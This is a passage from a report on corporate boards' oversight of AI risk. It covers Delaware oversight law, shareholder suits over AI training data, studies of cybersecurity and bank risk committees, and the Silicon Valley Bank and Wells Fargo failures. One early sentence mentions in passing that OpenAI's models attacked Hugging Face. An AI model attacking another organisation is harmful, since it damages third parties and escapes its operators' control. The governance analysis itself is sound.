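A board has a strong reason to arrange regular reports on AI if AI is "mission-critical" to the company, but shareholders who sue the directors will usually also have to show that the company broke the law. Glasscock said that cybersecurity was mission-critical for online service providers and still dismissed the case against SolarWinds' directors.

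A legal violation by the company may be easier to find with AI than with cyberattacks. A hacked company is usually the victim of someone else's crime, but a lender whose model refuses applicants because of race breaks the law itself. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face was the victim, as Marriott was when it was hacked. OpenAI may not have committed a crime, because computer-crime laws generally require intent, but its directors could hardly call the company a victim.

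New AI statutes will also turn some business risks into legal ones. Suppose a frontier developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities to launch a model two weeks earlier. Where no law requires the test, skipping it is a business decision, however reckless. But if the developer promised the test in the safety framework it published under California's SB 53, skipping it could break state law. SB 53 also requires the developer to share employees' safety reports with its directors every quarter, so the directors would be more likely to know about the skipped test. In the Marriott case, the shareholders could not show that the directors knew of a violation.

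Voluntary promises don't have the same effect. A developer that ignored the White House Accord would be in much the same position as Marriott was when it fell short of the payment card standards.

### The first suits over AI

Shareholders have sued the directors of several technology companies over AI, though not in Delaware's courts. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' and officers' liability, describes a suit that a shareholder filed in California on April 24 against 14 current and former directors and officers of Adobe. The shareholder alleges that they knew Adobe was training AI on pirated books and followed an "ask forgiveness not approval" model.

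Similar suits followed against the directors of Microsoft on June 30 and Alphabet on November 11. The Alphabet suit also alleges that the company extracted people's voiceprints from voice recordings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). Apple's directors face a copyright suit too, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. All four suits allege that AI training broke the law and that the directors knew it, which avoids the problem that defeated the SolarWinds shareholders.

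The directors' best defense may be that the law was unsettled. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. A board whose lawyers had advised that training was legal would resemble TransUnion's board. A board that knew the company was using pirated copies would have a weaker defense, which may be why the Adobe and Alphabet complaints emphasize pirated data.

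Adobe and Alphabet are Delaware companies, so a California court would generally apply Delaware's oversight standard to their directors. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and Apple in California, so rulings in their cases would be weaker guides to Delaware law. The Microsoft shareholder alleges that the board "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI strategy, according to The D&O Diary. If those reports mentioned copyright violations, they could weaken the directors' defense, as the drug trial reports did in the Clovis case.

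The blog also reports that some insurers have written exclusions for AI claims, although strong competition among insurers makes them hard to impose now. An exclusion could be expensive for directors, because a Delaware company generally can't reimburse them for settling an oversight suit.

### What a chief AI officer owes

Directors depend on executives for most of what they know about AI, and executives have oversight duties of their own. Shareholders of McDonald's alleged that its head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, like directors, must make a good-faith effort to gather information and respond to red flags. An officer's duty usually covers only the officer's own area, though the officer may also have to report a serious enough warning from outside it. Shareholders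 still have to show that the officer acted in bad faith. Weeks later, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem.

A chief AI officer's area would be the company's AI, or whichever part of it the job covers. The officer needs a way to learn about serious failures and must report them to the chief executive or the board. If the lender's chief AI officer saw proof that the model was illegally refusing applicants and left it out of the risk committee's papers, the officer could face a red-flags claim even though the directors knew nothing about it.

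Officers also have less protection than directors against claims of carelessness. Since 2022, Delaware law has let a company's charter excuse officers from some damages, but not in suits brought by the company or on its behalf. A chief AI officer could therefore face claims for gross negligence as well as bad faith, although the board would normally decide whether the company should sue.

A company that leaves AI to a working group may find it hard to say which executive has the oversight duty. Appointing a chief AI officer helps only if the job description covers AI risks. An officer whose job is to persuade staff to use AI may have neither the information nor the authority to stop a dangerous system.

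### Why the minutes matter more since 2025

Shareholders build most oversight claims from the company's own records, and in March 2025 Delaware narrowed their right to inspect those records. Under the amended section 220, shareholders with a proper purpose can generally see the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. They can also see a few other formal records, such as recent financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires.

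Before the change, judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal records lacked the information shareholders sought. Now shareholders must show a compelling need for any specific record beyond the formal ones and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is necessary. A listed company can't escape inspection by keeping no minutes, because a judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might include emails.

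The wording leaves some doubt about reports that directors did not act on. If the lender's risk committee read a quarterly AI report and took no action, the company might argue that shareholders have no right to see it. The minutes might then be the only evidence that the committee had discussed AI.

Board records can help either side in a lawsuit. Marriott gave its shareholders about 3,000 pages before they sued, and Will used those documents to show how often the board had discussed cybersecurity. SolarWinds produced minutes of an April 2020 audit committee discussion of cyber risk only after shareholders had alleged that no such discussion took place. The late minutes did not change Glasscock's ruling, but a company can't count on that, because Laster inferred from Kandi's missing minutes that its audit committee had not met.

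Shareholders who sue without first inspecting the company's records are in a weak position. A T-Mobile investor alleged that the company had pooled customers' data for its German parent's AI projects, making it easier for hackers to steal. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2024 (Morris James, *Chancery Holds Plaintiff Fails to Meet Rule 23.1 Pleading Standard*). When the investor appealed, Justice Valihura told the investor's lawyer that "you basically just relied on public sources like YouTube videos" (Bloomberg Law, *T-Mobile Data Aggregation Concerns Probed by Delaware High Court*, 2025). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal a few weeks later.

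The lender's minutes should therefore be specific. They might record that the risk committee asked why refusals had doubled in two districts, told managers to restore the old model by Friday, and asked for new test results in June.

### One failure under three structures

Suppose the lender's March update makes the model reject qualified applicants from mostly Black neighborhoods, which violates federal fair lending law. Staff notice in May, but the lender keeps using the model for two years, until a regulator makes it pay $90 million. The board has 12 directors.

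If a four-member risk committee met every quarter and received reports on the model, shareholders could not plausibly say that the board had no reporting system. They could still bring a red-flags claim, and its strength would depend on what was in the reports and how the committee responded. If the lender's lawyers had warned that the refusals were illegal and the committee kept the model to protect profits, the case would be at least as strong as the one against the Regions directors. If the committee had ordered a repair that took too long, the case would look more like Marriott.

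If the board named the same committee but it never met, shareholders could bring a reporting-system claim. The Delaware Court of Chancery said in the SolarWinds case that assigning a subject to a committee that fails to meet does not block an oversight claim. Shareholders probably could not bring a red-flags claim, because no warning had reached the directors.

A committee that met but never discussed AI would be a harder case. Its members would cite SolarWinds, where the board went 26 months without a report. Shareholders would reply that SolarWinds was a newly listed company facing a business risk, while the lender had to obey fair lending laws. Their claim would be stronger than the one against SolarWinds' directors, but it might still fail.

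If the lender had no committee and no regular discussion by the full board, it would resemble Blue Bell and the drug maker Teligent. Teligent's former directors and officers allegedly had no adequate system for overseeing compliance with FDA rules. Bonadurer, of the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that most of those claims survived a motion to dismiss in September 2025. But if the lender's full board had reviewed the model regularly, the lack of a committee would not matter.

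| Structure | Reporting-system claim | Red-flags claim | Directors most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named committee that met and received reports | Very weak | Open if members knew of the lawbreaking and let it continue | The four members, and any others they told |
| Named committee that did not meet | Open | Weak unless a warning reached directors another way | The four members, and any others who knew it was not meeting |
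| No committee and no regular board discussion | Strongest | Weak unless a warning reached directors another way | All 12 |

Claims against only the four committee members would probably fail, because those four make up less than half of the board that decides whether the lender sues. The chief AI officer could face a claim under any of the three structures if staff had reported the refusals in May and the officer had kept quiet.

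The result changes if the update instead makes the model approve too many risky borrowers. The lender might still lose $90 million, but if it broke no law, a shareholder suit would probably fail under all three structures.

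## Whether the choice of committee changed cybersecurity results

Researchers have tried to find out whether a different committee would have caught cybersecurity problems, a question judges don't have to ask. Boards had to decide who would oversee hacking risk well before they had to decide about AI, and hackers have since broken into enough companies for researchers to compare the results.

EY's *Cybersecurity disclosures* reports that 81% of 79 Fortune 100 companies assigned cybersecurity oversight to the audit committee in 2024, up from 61% in 2018. Risk committees had a role at 13% of the companies and technology committees at 10%, up from 9% each in 2018. Some companies named more than one committee. NACD's *Cybersecurity Oversight Disclosures* gives EY's 2025 figure for the audit committee as 78%, a drop of only about two companies.

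The pattern is similar across the S&P 500. Radical Compliance's *Are Boards Getting Cyber Wrong?* describes a count of 464 companies by MyLogIQ, a software firm that studies corporate filings. In 2025, 70% gave cybersecurity to the audit committee, 9% kept it with the full board (down from 13% in 2023) and 8% used a technology committee. But many boards had named a committee without setting a schedule for its reports, since 45% of boards heard about cybersecurity only on an irregular or ad hoc basis. Only 31% had quarterly briefings.

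### More reported breaches with a technology committee

The first studies linked technology committees to more breaches, although better oversight of technology should lead to fewer. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) examined breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. Young committees and attacks by outsiders accounted for most of the difference, and companies became less likely to suffer a breach as their committees became more established. Attacks by outsiders also lowered the share price less at companies with a technology committee, so investors may have thought the committee was useful.

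Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, found a similar pattern in the S&P 1500 from 2005 to 2013. Companies with a technology committee had almost three times the odds of a reported breach, after adjusting for company size, debt, industry and other differences. But the published percentages imply that only five of the 127 breaches happened at these companies.

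| | Company-years | Reported breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology committee | 230 | 5 | 2.2% |
| No technology committee | 9,403 | 122 | 1.3% |

A company-year is one company observed for one year. The two rates would have been equal if the first row had two fewer breaches, so the difference is weak evidence that technology committees do harm.

Haislip and colleagues think the committees helped companies detect and report breaches. They also found fewer reported breaches where the chief financial officer had IT expertise, and took this as a sign of better prevention. Both explanations are plausible, but if both are accepted, either more or fewer reported breaches can count as a good result. The researchers acknowledge that companies with technology committees may really have suffered more breaches.

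A much larger study, Frank's Drexel University doctoral dissertation *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, had the same difficulty. It examined 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. Most of the arrangements studied, including technology committees, cybersecurity committees and directors with technical backgrounds, were associated with more breaches. Frank suspects reverse causation, in which boards set up committees or recruit experts after a breach.

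### How a useful committee can look harmful

Boards may create committees because their companies have had failures or because they expect trouble. If so, companies with more risk or past failures are more likely to adopt a given structure, which creates a misleading correlation between that structure and cybersecurity results, known as a selection effect.

Suppose 400 of 2,000 companies hold data that hackers especially want, such as credit card numbers. Without a technology committee, each of these 400 has a 10% chance of a breach in a year, and each of the other 1,600 has a 2% chance. Suppose also that a technology committee halves a company's risk. The boards of the 400 know they are likely targets, so 300 of them have a committee, compared with 100 of the other 1,600.

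| | With a committee | Breaches | Without a committee | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting targets | 300 | 15 (5%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Other companies | 100 | 1 (1%) | 1,500 | 30 (2%) |
| All companies | 400 | 16 (4%) | 1,600 | 40 (2.5%) |

The committees have prevented 16 breaches, but a researcher who saw only the bottom row would find that breaches were 60% more common at companies with a committee. Comparing companies that are similarly tempting to hackers, as the first two rows do, would solve the problem. Researchers can't measure exactly how tempting each company is, though, so they have to rely on rough substitutes such as size and industry.

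Better detection can also make a good committee look bad, because a company can report only the breaches it finds. Suppose 1,000 companies without a committee suffer 40 breaches and find half of them, so they report 20. Another 1,000 similar companies have committees that prevent a quarter of breaches and insist on better monitoring. These companies suffer 30 breaches and find 90% of them, so they report 27. The second group has 25% fewer breaches than the first but reports 35% more.

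In preliminary results, Xu, Liu and Li (*Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, 2023) found that among public companies breached between 2010 and 2021, those with technology committees identified the breaches sooner. The researchers had not yet ruled out the possibility that companies with better security were also more likely to have such a committee.

Both effects could explain why Higgs and colleagues found that the committee's age mattered. A company may create a committee because it is already in danger, and the committee's first serious inquiry may uncover an old intrusion. The later improvement could mean that the committee learned its job, or just that an unusually bad period had ended. A board should therefore be slow to judge a new committee by the number of incidents reported in its first year.

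### Attempts at a fairer comparison

Frank also compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a retailer's large store of card numbers. Companies had significantly fewer breaches in the years when they had a cybersecurity committee.

This result is more encouraging, but it could overstate how much the committees help. If a company suffers a breach about once in 20 years and its board creates a committee just after one, the breach counts against the years without a committee. The next few years will probably pass without another, whatever the committee does. The simple comparison may therefore be biased against committees, and the comparison over time in their favor.

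A change in the law can help, because it gives boards a reason to act that is unrelated to their own past breaches. *Across the Pond* (Klein, Manini and Shi, 2021) uses the General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016, as such a change. The law also applies to US companies whose websites have European users, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

Klein and colleagues read the proxy statements of 2,093 US companies from before and after the law passed. The share that assigned cyber risk to the full board or a committee rose from 9% to 17%, and the number using the audit committee almost tripled. They used health care companies as a comparison group because a US privacy law already covered them. Assignments to the board or a committee rose faster at the other companies, which suggests that the new law caused part of the increase.

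Klein and colleagues then counted breaches from 2017 to 2019. Companies were less likely to report one if they had newly assigned cyber risk to the full board, a risk committee or a technology committee. Assigning it to the audit committee was not among the changes linked to fewer breaches. This study comes closest of those here to directly testing the choice between committees, and its results are unfavorable to the audit committee, the most popular option.

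However, the law did not tell boards which committee to use. Boards that took security most seriously may have chosen a technology committee, while less interested boards may have just added the subject to the audit committee's work. The groups were also small. Before the law, only about 24 of the companies had a technology committee overseeing cyber risk, and about 31 had a risk committee overseeing it. The law provides fairly good evidence of why boards changed their oversight, but much weaker evidence that one committee prevented more breaches than another.

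Klein and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Ittner and Keusch on risk in general. It found no direct link between where a board placed risk oversight and how risky the company's shares were. But companies whose boards did more to oversee risk had more sophisticated risk management.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* tests directors' expertise rather than the choice of committee. It compares breaches at US public companies from 2010 to 2021 with the share of directors who had an IT-related degree. Companies with a larger share had fewer breaches, especially breaches that depend on human error, such as phishing. They also lost fewer records and less money when breaches happened. Directors with IT degrees did not seem to push for more IT spending, but they made more difference where funding was sufficient.

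The study uses state breach-disclosure laws to try to isolate cause and effect, because the laws took effect at different times and changed the local supply of directors with IT expertise. This works only if the laws affected breaches through those directors alone. A disclosure law could also lead companies to improve their security or report more breaches, regardless of who was on the board. The result is still better evidence for the value of expertise than a simple comparison would be, but it fits poorly with Frank's finding that directors with technical backgrounds were associated with more breaches. Frank counted work experience rather than degrees, which may explain part of the discrepancy, and the selection effect may explain the rest.

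### Security ratings

Ratings of a company's defenses avoid the problem of undetected breaches. Bitsight, a cybersecurity company, rates companies from 250 to 900 using signs of weak or strong security visible from outside. *Companies With Advanced Cybersecurity Performance Deliver Nearly Four Times’ Higher Shareholder Return*, by Bitsight and Diligent, which sells software to boards, compares these ratings at 4,149 companies in seven countries.

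| Comparison | First group's rating | Second group's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized risk committee, or only an audit committee | 730 | 720 |
| Either committee, or neither | 710 | 650 |
| Cyber expert on one of those committees, or elsewhere on the board | 700 | 580 |

The first row matters most to a board choosing between committees, and it shows almost no difference. Bitsight rates companies in steps of ten, so this is the smallest gap the comparison could have found. Frimpong, Schindlinger and Vadala also did not check who oversaw cybersecurity, but assumed the audit committee did wherever a company had no specialized committee for cyber, risk or safety.

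The gap in the second row may have little to do with oversight, because a listed company without an audit committee is unusual in most of these countries. Japan is an exception. Many listed companies there have a separate board of auditors instead, so the comparison may partly be between Japan and the other countries.

The third row has the largest gap, and Diligent and Bitsight concluded that experts must take part directly in cyber oversight. The advice is sensible, but a rating of 580 falls in a band that contains only 12% of the companies, and few boards would have had an expert under the study's narrow definition. Companies with an expert on the committee also rated slightly lower than all companies with either committee (700 against 710). Some boards may have recruited an expert because their security was weak, and the researchers compared averages without adjusting for this.

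Both companies also have a commercial interest in the findings. Bitsight sells the ratings, and Diligent used the announcement to promote a certificate in overseeing cyber risk.

### What happens when directors question the expert

Lowry, Vance and Vance (2025) interviewed 38 people for *Inexpert Supervision* to learn what directors do with security reports, which counts of breaches and ratings can't show. Twenty were directors, of whom 16 served on an audit committee and five had worked in cybersecurity. The others were 11 executives in charge of security and seven consultants who advised boards. For three of the directors, the researchers also interviewed the security chief who reported to them.

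Lowry and colleagues asked when oversight was substantive, meaning that directors independently checked what managers told them, and when it was symbolic, meaning that directors did the expected things without much effect. They traced symbolic oversight to directors who were unsure how to oversee cybersecurity, copied the practices that regulators, other boards and professional bodies recommended, and sincerely believed that this was enough. Earlier research had often attributed symbolic oversight to powerful managers or to boards that wanted to look responsible.

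The boards in the study received reports from the security chief at least once a year, but an expert director called a typical briefing "a dialogue of the deaf". Most of the experts said that directors without a security background asked few questions or very general ones, such as "How are we doing?" After an attack on another company made the news, these directors asked whether it could happen to them. Some used lists of questions from NACD, the directors' association, without fully understanding them. One consultant said that anyone could look up a first question, but that expertise showed in the follow-up questions, which depend on the previous answer.

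Security chiefs therefore spent much of their time with the board teaching it. They explained basic concepts, decided what directors should see and told them what level of security to aim for. One even gave the board a list of questions to ask. Lowry and colleagues call this "circular governance", because the executives set the terms of their own oversight. Extra effort by directors did not necessarily help. One director without a security background met the company's technology and security chiefs every two months, but the technology chief regarded the meetings as training for the director.

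An expert director at another company asked for an independent review of its security. When the other directors asked what the problem was, the expert replied that nobody could know what to worry about without a review. The security chief later admitted that the company would not have commissioned the review without this pressure, and that it forced the security team to measure its own progress properly.

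Expertise also affected how much directors trusted the reports. Most directors without it doubted that security chiefs would hide bad news, or thought they couldn't. Of the 16 executives and consultants whose views the researchers classified, 12 considered hidden bad news a real concern. One security chief described a former boss who wanted every board presentation to show performance in the best possible light. The researchers also asked 33 other security chiefs what share of their peers filtered reports to make themselves or their bosses look better, and the median answer was 40%. Only 2% of the people invited to take this survey responded, so the 40% figure is a rough guide at best.

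### Why boards did not recruit experts

*Inexpert Supervision* also reports that fewer than 15% of 1,000 randomly chosen Russell 3000 companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise, while all 1,000 disclosed a financial expert. Some interviewees said that suitable candidates were scarce, or that a board should not give up a seat to someone who could contribute on only one subject.

Lowry and colleagues think the deeper reason is that directors without expertise did not see what they were missing. Of the 15 directors whose views the researchers classified, eight said a board could oversee cybersecurity effectively without an expert. They relied on general business judgment, short courses and the option of hiring consultants. One of these eight invited the company's security chief to join the interview and said an expert on the board would not improve oversight. The security chief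 disagreed, saying an expert would make it deeper and more structured.

Lowry and colleagues expect stronger incentives to have little effect on directors who already think they are doing the job well. If so, the threat of lawsuits may do little to improve these directors' oversight. They would also pass Delaware's test of good faith, because they are trying to do the job.

The study's main weakness is that experts have an interest in saying that expertise matters, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers did not measure whether companies with expert directors suffered fewer breaches. Since nearly all the directors responsible for cybersecurity sat on audit committees, the interviews can't show that a technology committee would have done better. If those directors moved to a technology committee, they would presumably ask the same questions.

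British research supports the same conclusion. *Where Are We on Cyber?*, based on interviews with 18 directors, executives and consultants at some of the largest UK companies, found that board members often avoided asking the right questions because they feared looking like novices. Their boards tended to reduce cybersecurity to decisions about budgets.

Harvard Business Review (2026), however, argues, also from interviews, that recruiting directors with cyber expertise is the wrong use of a board's time and effort. One technology specialist who sits on several boards admitted struggling to keep up with AI and cybersecurity. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) found that directors are becoming more confident in their oversight of cybersecurity. If Lowry and colleagues are right, that confidence is weak evidence that the oversight is good.

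### How far the cyber evidence applies to AI

The evidence from cybersecurity gives no strong reason to prefer one committee over another for AI. It somewhat better supports including directors who can understand a technical answer. In *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Lowry and colleagues name AI as another area where boards increasingly need technical literacy. Few directors have AI expertise, so a chief AI officer could easily end up teaching the board what to ask, as the security chiefs did.

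If the managers of the credit model choose what to report to the consumer lender's risk committee, they might choose the 95% accuracy figure, which sounds impressive but means very little. The committee could instead have someone outside the AI team, such as internal audit or an independent reviewer, choose the measurements and explain them. The committee would still need expertise of its own, but it would rely less on the people it oversees to judge their own work.

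The selection effect and better detection will also distort comparisons between companies with and without AI committees, so early studies may well show that companies with them report more AI failures.

AI risk is also harder to oversee than cybersecurity risk. Almost everyone at a company wants to keep hackers out, but managers may want to keep a faulty AI model running because it makes money, which gives them another reason to filter what the board hears. Cybersecurity is also a more established profession. In EY's 2024 review, 70% of the companies said a chief information security officer briefed the board, and 47% said they followed the security framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Far fewer companies name an executive who briefs the board on AI.

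Researchers will also have less data on AI failures than on data breaches. The breach studies relied on US state laws that require companies to disclose many breaches, but no similar law covers most AI failures. If a chatbot gives thousands of customers wrong answers, the failure may never appear in any database.

For a company that uses AI, though, AI failures can be easier to count than intrusions. The lender can estimate how often its model is wrong from its monthly sample of loan approvals, but it has no similar way to estimate how many intrusions it missed. Its board could therefore learn within months whether errors were falling under a new committee, but it couldn't be sure the committee was the reason. A frontier developer worried about a rare catastrophe has no comparable error rate to track.

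## Whether dedicated committees prevented safety and compliance failures

Banks, coal mining companies and oil refiners also have to guard against disasters that are too rare to track as an error rate. Many of them had board committees to oversee these risks long before boards worried about AI. Researchers have compared banks with and without risk committees, and official inquiries have reconstructed what several committees knew before a serious failure.

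### Banks that had to form a committee

Before 2010, US banks could decide whether to have a risk committee. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) examines listed banks from 2003 to 2018. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in the sample with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. After the researchers adjusted for size, complexity and other differences, banks with a committee had no fewer bad loans and no better share returns during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008 than banks without one, and their return on assets was lower. But this comparison used only 77 observations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

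The Dodd-Frank Act originally required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and from 2014 more than 90% of the large banks in the sample had one. The law made some boards form committees they had chosen to do without, which reduces the selection effect that distorted the cybersecurity studies.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us* (2023), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen, describes two such comparisons, using data from 2005 to 2018. One compared banks that had to add a committee or a chief risk officer, before and after they did so, with banks that already had one. The other took banks with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion and compared those above the $10 billion threshold with those below it. The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. The four other measures included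 bad loans and the estimated chance of default.

The researchers ran 120 versions of these tests. Risk was significantly lower after the mandate in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction, so the 3% is not evidence of a benefit. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, but many of the tests used the same banks and overlapping data, so it is weak evidence that the committees increased risk.

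An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, also found that bank risk fell after the law passed, but neither the committees nor the chief risk officers seemed to be the cause. Simply comparing banks before and after 2010 would have made the committees appear responsible for the decline.

Stulz and colleagues also found no fall in risk at banks that formed a committee because the law required it. These boards may have been right not to want one. A bank that mainly lends to households and small firms can see most of its risk in its loan losses, which the audit committee already reviews. A bank that trades derivatives also needs forward-looking estimates, which its accountants don't produce and which have no standard rules. Before the law, larger and more complex banks were more likely to have a committee. The same reasoning applies to a company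 that depends heavily on AI models, because its accounts don't record a model's error rate.

A committee could also do its job well without lowering risk, since a board that trusts its measurements may decide to take more risk. The law also gave the committees a lot of other work. In 2017 the researchers interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees, 14 of them at banks, and found that regulatory matters took up just over half of the committees' meeting time on average.

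The interviews are more favorable to the committees than the statistics are. Nearly all the chairs said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, often by phone between meetings, and none wanted to hand risk back to the audit committee. But chairs are unlikely to call their own committees useless. When asked how often their committee disagreed with managers over risk policy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs answered 1.7 on average. That could mean that the managers were good or that the committees were reluctant to challenge them.

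Frontier developers that form a committee because they signed the White House Accord resemble the banks that waited to form one until the law required it. The bank studies give little reason to expect that having a committee will make a difference by itself.

### Strong risk staff and expert members

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) reached a more encouraging result by scoring banks on the strength and independence of their whole risk function, rather than on a committee alone. A bank got credit for a senior, well-paid chief risk officer as well as for an active board committee with banking experience.

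Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better share returns and lower tail risk (the average loss on a bank's shares on their worst trading days) during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

These banks chose their own risk systems, so a bank's caution may explain both its stronger risk staff and its safer loans. In a 2010 version covering the 74 largest listed bank holding companies, Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, as Frank did with companies in the data breach study. But a board that becomes more cautious might hire a stronger chief risk officer and cut back on risky loans in the same year.

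The evidence on voluntary committees is mixed. According to Stulz and colleagues, banks that set one up before 2010 had smaller losses on their worst trading days, but their shares were more volatile overall and returned less. Expertise seemed to matter more. Bad loans were lower by about 0.25% of assets when half of a voluntary committee's members had risk expertise than when none did, a large difference given that the 2006 average for banks with a committee was 0.5%. But at banks that formed their committees in 2010 or later, greater expertise went with higher loan losses and higher profits. The study also defined expertise loosely, counting any member with an MBA.

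Overall, the bank studies support having a powerful chief risk officer and a committee whose members understand the subject. But they measure share prices and loans, not the deaths, injuries and lawbreaking that a safety committee has to prevent.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had the risk committee that federal rules required. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank.

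The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse found that the bank had breached its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank responded to a breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money. This lowered the measured risk, but the bank still held the same bonds. It also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

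The consumer lender could make the same mistake with its 5% limit on wrong approvals. If managers stopped counting a loan as an error when the borrower had missed only one payment, the model would pass its monthly test without improving. A risk committee therefore has to approve changes to how staff measure a risk, as well as changes to the limit.

On May 31, 2022, nine months before the collapse, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's banking regulator sent the directors a critical letter. It said that:

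- the risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer
- the committee received limited and inconsistent reports, and the board had not adequately challenged managers to improve them
- the board lacked members with experience of managing risk at a large financial institution
- the risk and audit committees relied heavily on the chief executive to judge how well the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit were doing
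- senior managers' pay was not linked to the bank's risk-management goals.

The audit committee did little better. Internal audit left the bank's independent risk staff out of its plans for 2020 and 2021, despite signs that they were struggling, and the committee did not effectively challenge this. Moving oversight from one committee to the other would probably not have helped.

The supervisors gave the board three months to produce a plan, but the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) quotes Clifford Rossi, a former chief risk officer of a Citigroup lending business, as saying that such long vacancies happen but can make it hard to manage risk across a company. Rossi was also struck by the committee's apparent lack of risk expertise.

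The letter is unusually good evidence because the supervisors wrote it before they knew the bank would fail. They described a committee with too little information and expertise. But directors didn't need expertise to notice that the bank kept breaching its own limits, and the supervisors wrote that the board had not held managers accountable for the breaches.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's risk committee tried harder, but managers misinformed it. For years, branch employees under pressure to meet sales goals had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The board created the committee in 2011 and filled it with the chairs of its other standing committees. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm, nobody identified sales practices to the committee as a significant risk until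 February 2014, after the Los Angeles Times exposed the problem.

The audit committee's papers had mentioned "sales integrity" cases since at least 2002, alongside embezzlement, expense fraud and other staff misconduct. The quarterly reports from internal audit and security were 50 to 150 pages long, and almost none of their opening summaries mentioned sales integrity. Any director could have read about the cases, but managers gave them no reason to think the cases were important.

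| Date | What directors heard | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Risk committee: sales practices are a "High" risk, one of 19 on a list | 1,229 employees had left or lost their jobs over sales practices in 2013 |
| February 2015 | Risk committee: the risk has fallen to "Medium" | Another 1,293 had gone in 2014 |
| May 2015 | Risk committee: the bank has dismissed 230 employees | The total for 2013 and 2014 was 2,522 |
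| May 2016 | Audit committee: 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | These were the first accurate totals to reach directors |
| September 2016 | Full board: about 5,300 dismissals since 2011 | The bank settled with the authorities and dropped its sales goals |

The figure of 230 came from a narrower investigation. The committee had asked how many employees in total had lost their jobs over sales practices, and a draft of the May 2015 presentation said that about 1% of employees in the regional bank had in 2013 and 2014. Managers deleted the 1% figure during a conference call. The directors' report concludes that they most likely did so because the division's own risk officer, backed by the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, objected that it was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended the figure.

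The committee challenged what it heard. Its chair, Enrique Hernandez, complained in April 2015 that a presentation by Tolstedt was unsatisfactory, and the members sharply criticized the one in May. The board and the committee approved hiring outside consultants. In December, Hernandez and the lead independent director told the chief executive, John Stumpf, that Tolstedt could no longer lead the division effectively, but she stayed until the end of July 2016.

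The chief risk officer could do little, because he depended on Tolstedt's risk officer for information and could only try to persuade her division to act. But the directors had authority, since they could have replaced Stumpf if he refused to replace Tolstedt. Their own report says they should have pushed Stumpf harder, insisted on more detailed plans from managers, and brought the bank's scattered risk staff under central control sooner.

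The directors were partly investigating themselves, since Hernandez was one of the four who ran the inquiry, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that their report mostly ignored the board's central role in the scandal. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report on Wells Fargo* is also more critical than the directors' report, describing "red flags everywhere", beginning with an internal investigation in 2004. The dates and figures in the directors' report are specific enough to be useful, but its claim that managers were mainly to blame warrants more caution.

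An AI developer's safety committee could receive a misleadingly low figure, like the 230 reported to Wells Fargo's committee. If the team that built a model also decides which failed tests count as serious, it can give the committee a small number that is accurate by its own definition. Wells Fargo's committee needed to hear directly from the internal investigators, who had the real total.

### Massey Energy

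Directors of the coal company Massey Energy had plenty of bad news from outside the company. The Delaware judge Leo Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, set out the facts he thought a trial would probably establish. A fire at one of Massey's mines killed two miners in 2006, and the company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over it. Shareholders had already sued the directors, and a 2008 settlement required the board to form a safety and environmental committee, which was to report to the full board every quarter on the company's compliance with mine safety law. Motley Rice, the law firm that brought the suit, announced the committee as one of several "significant structural changes".

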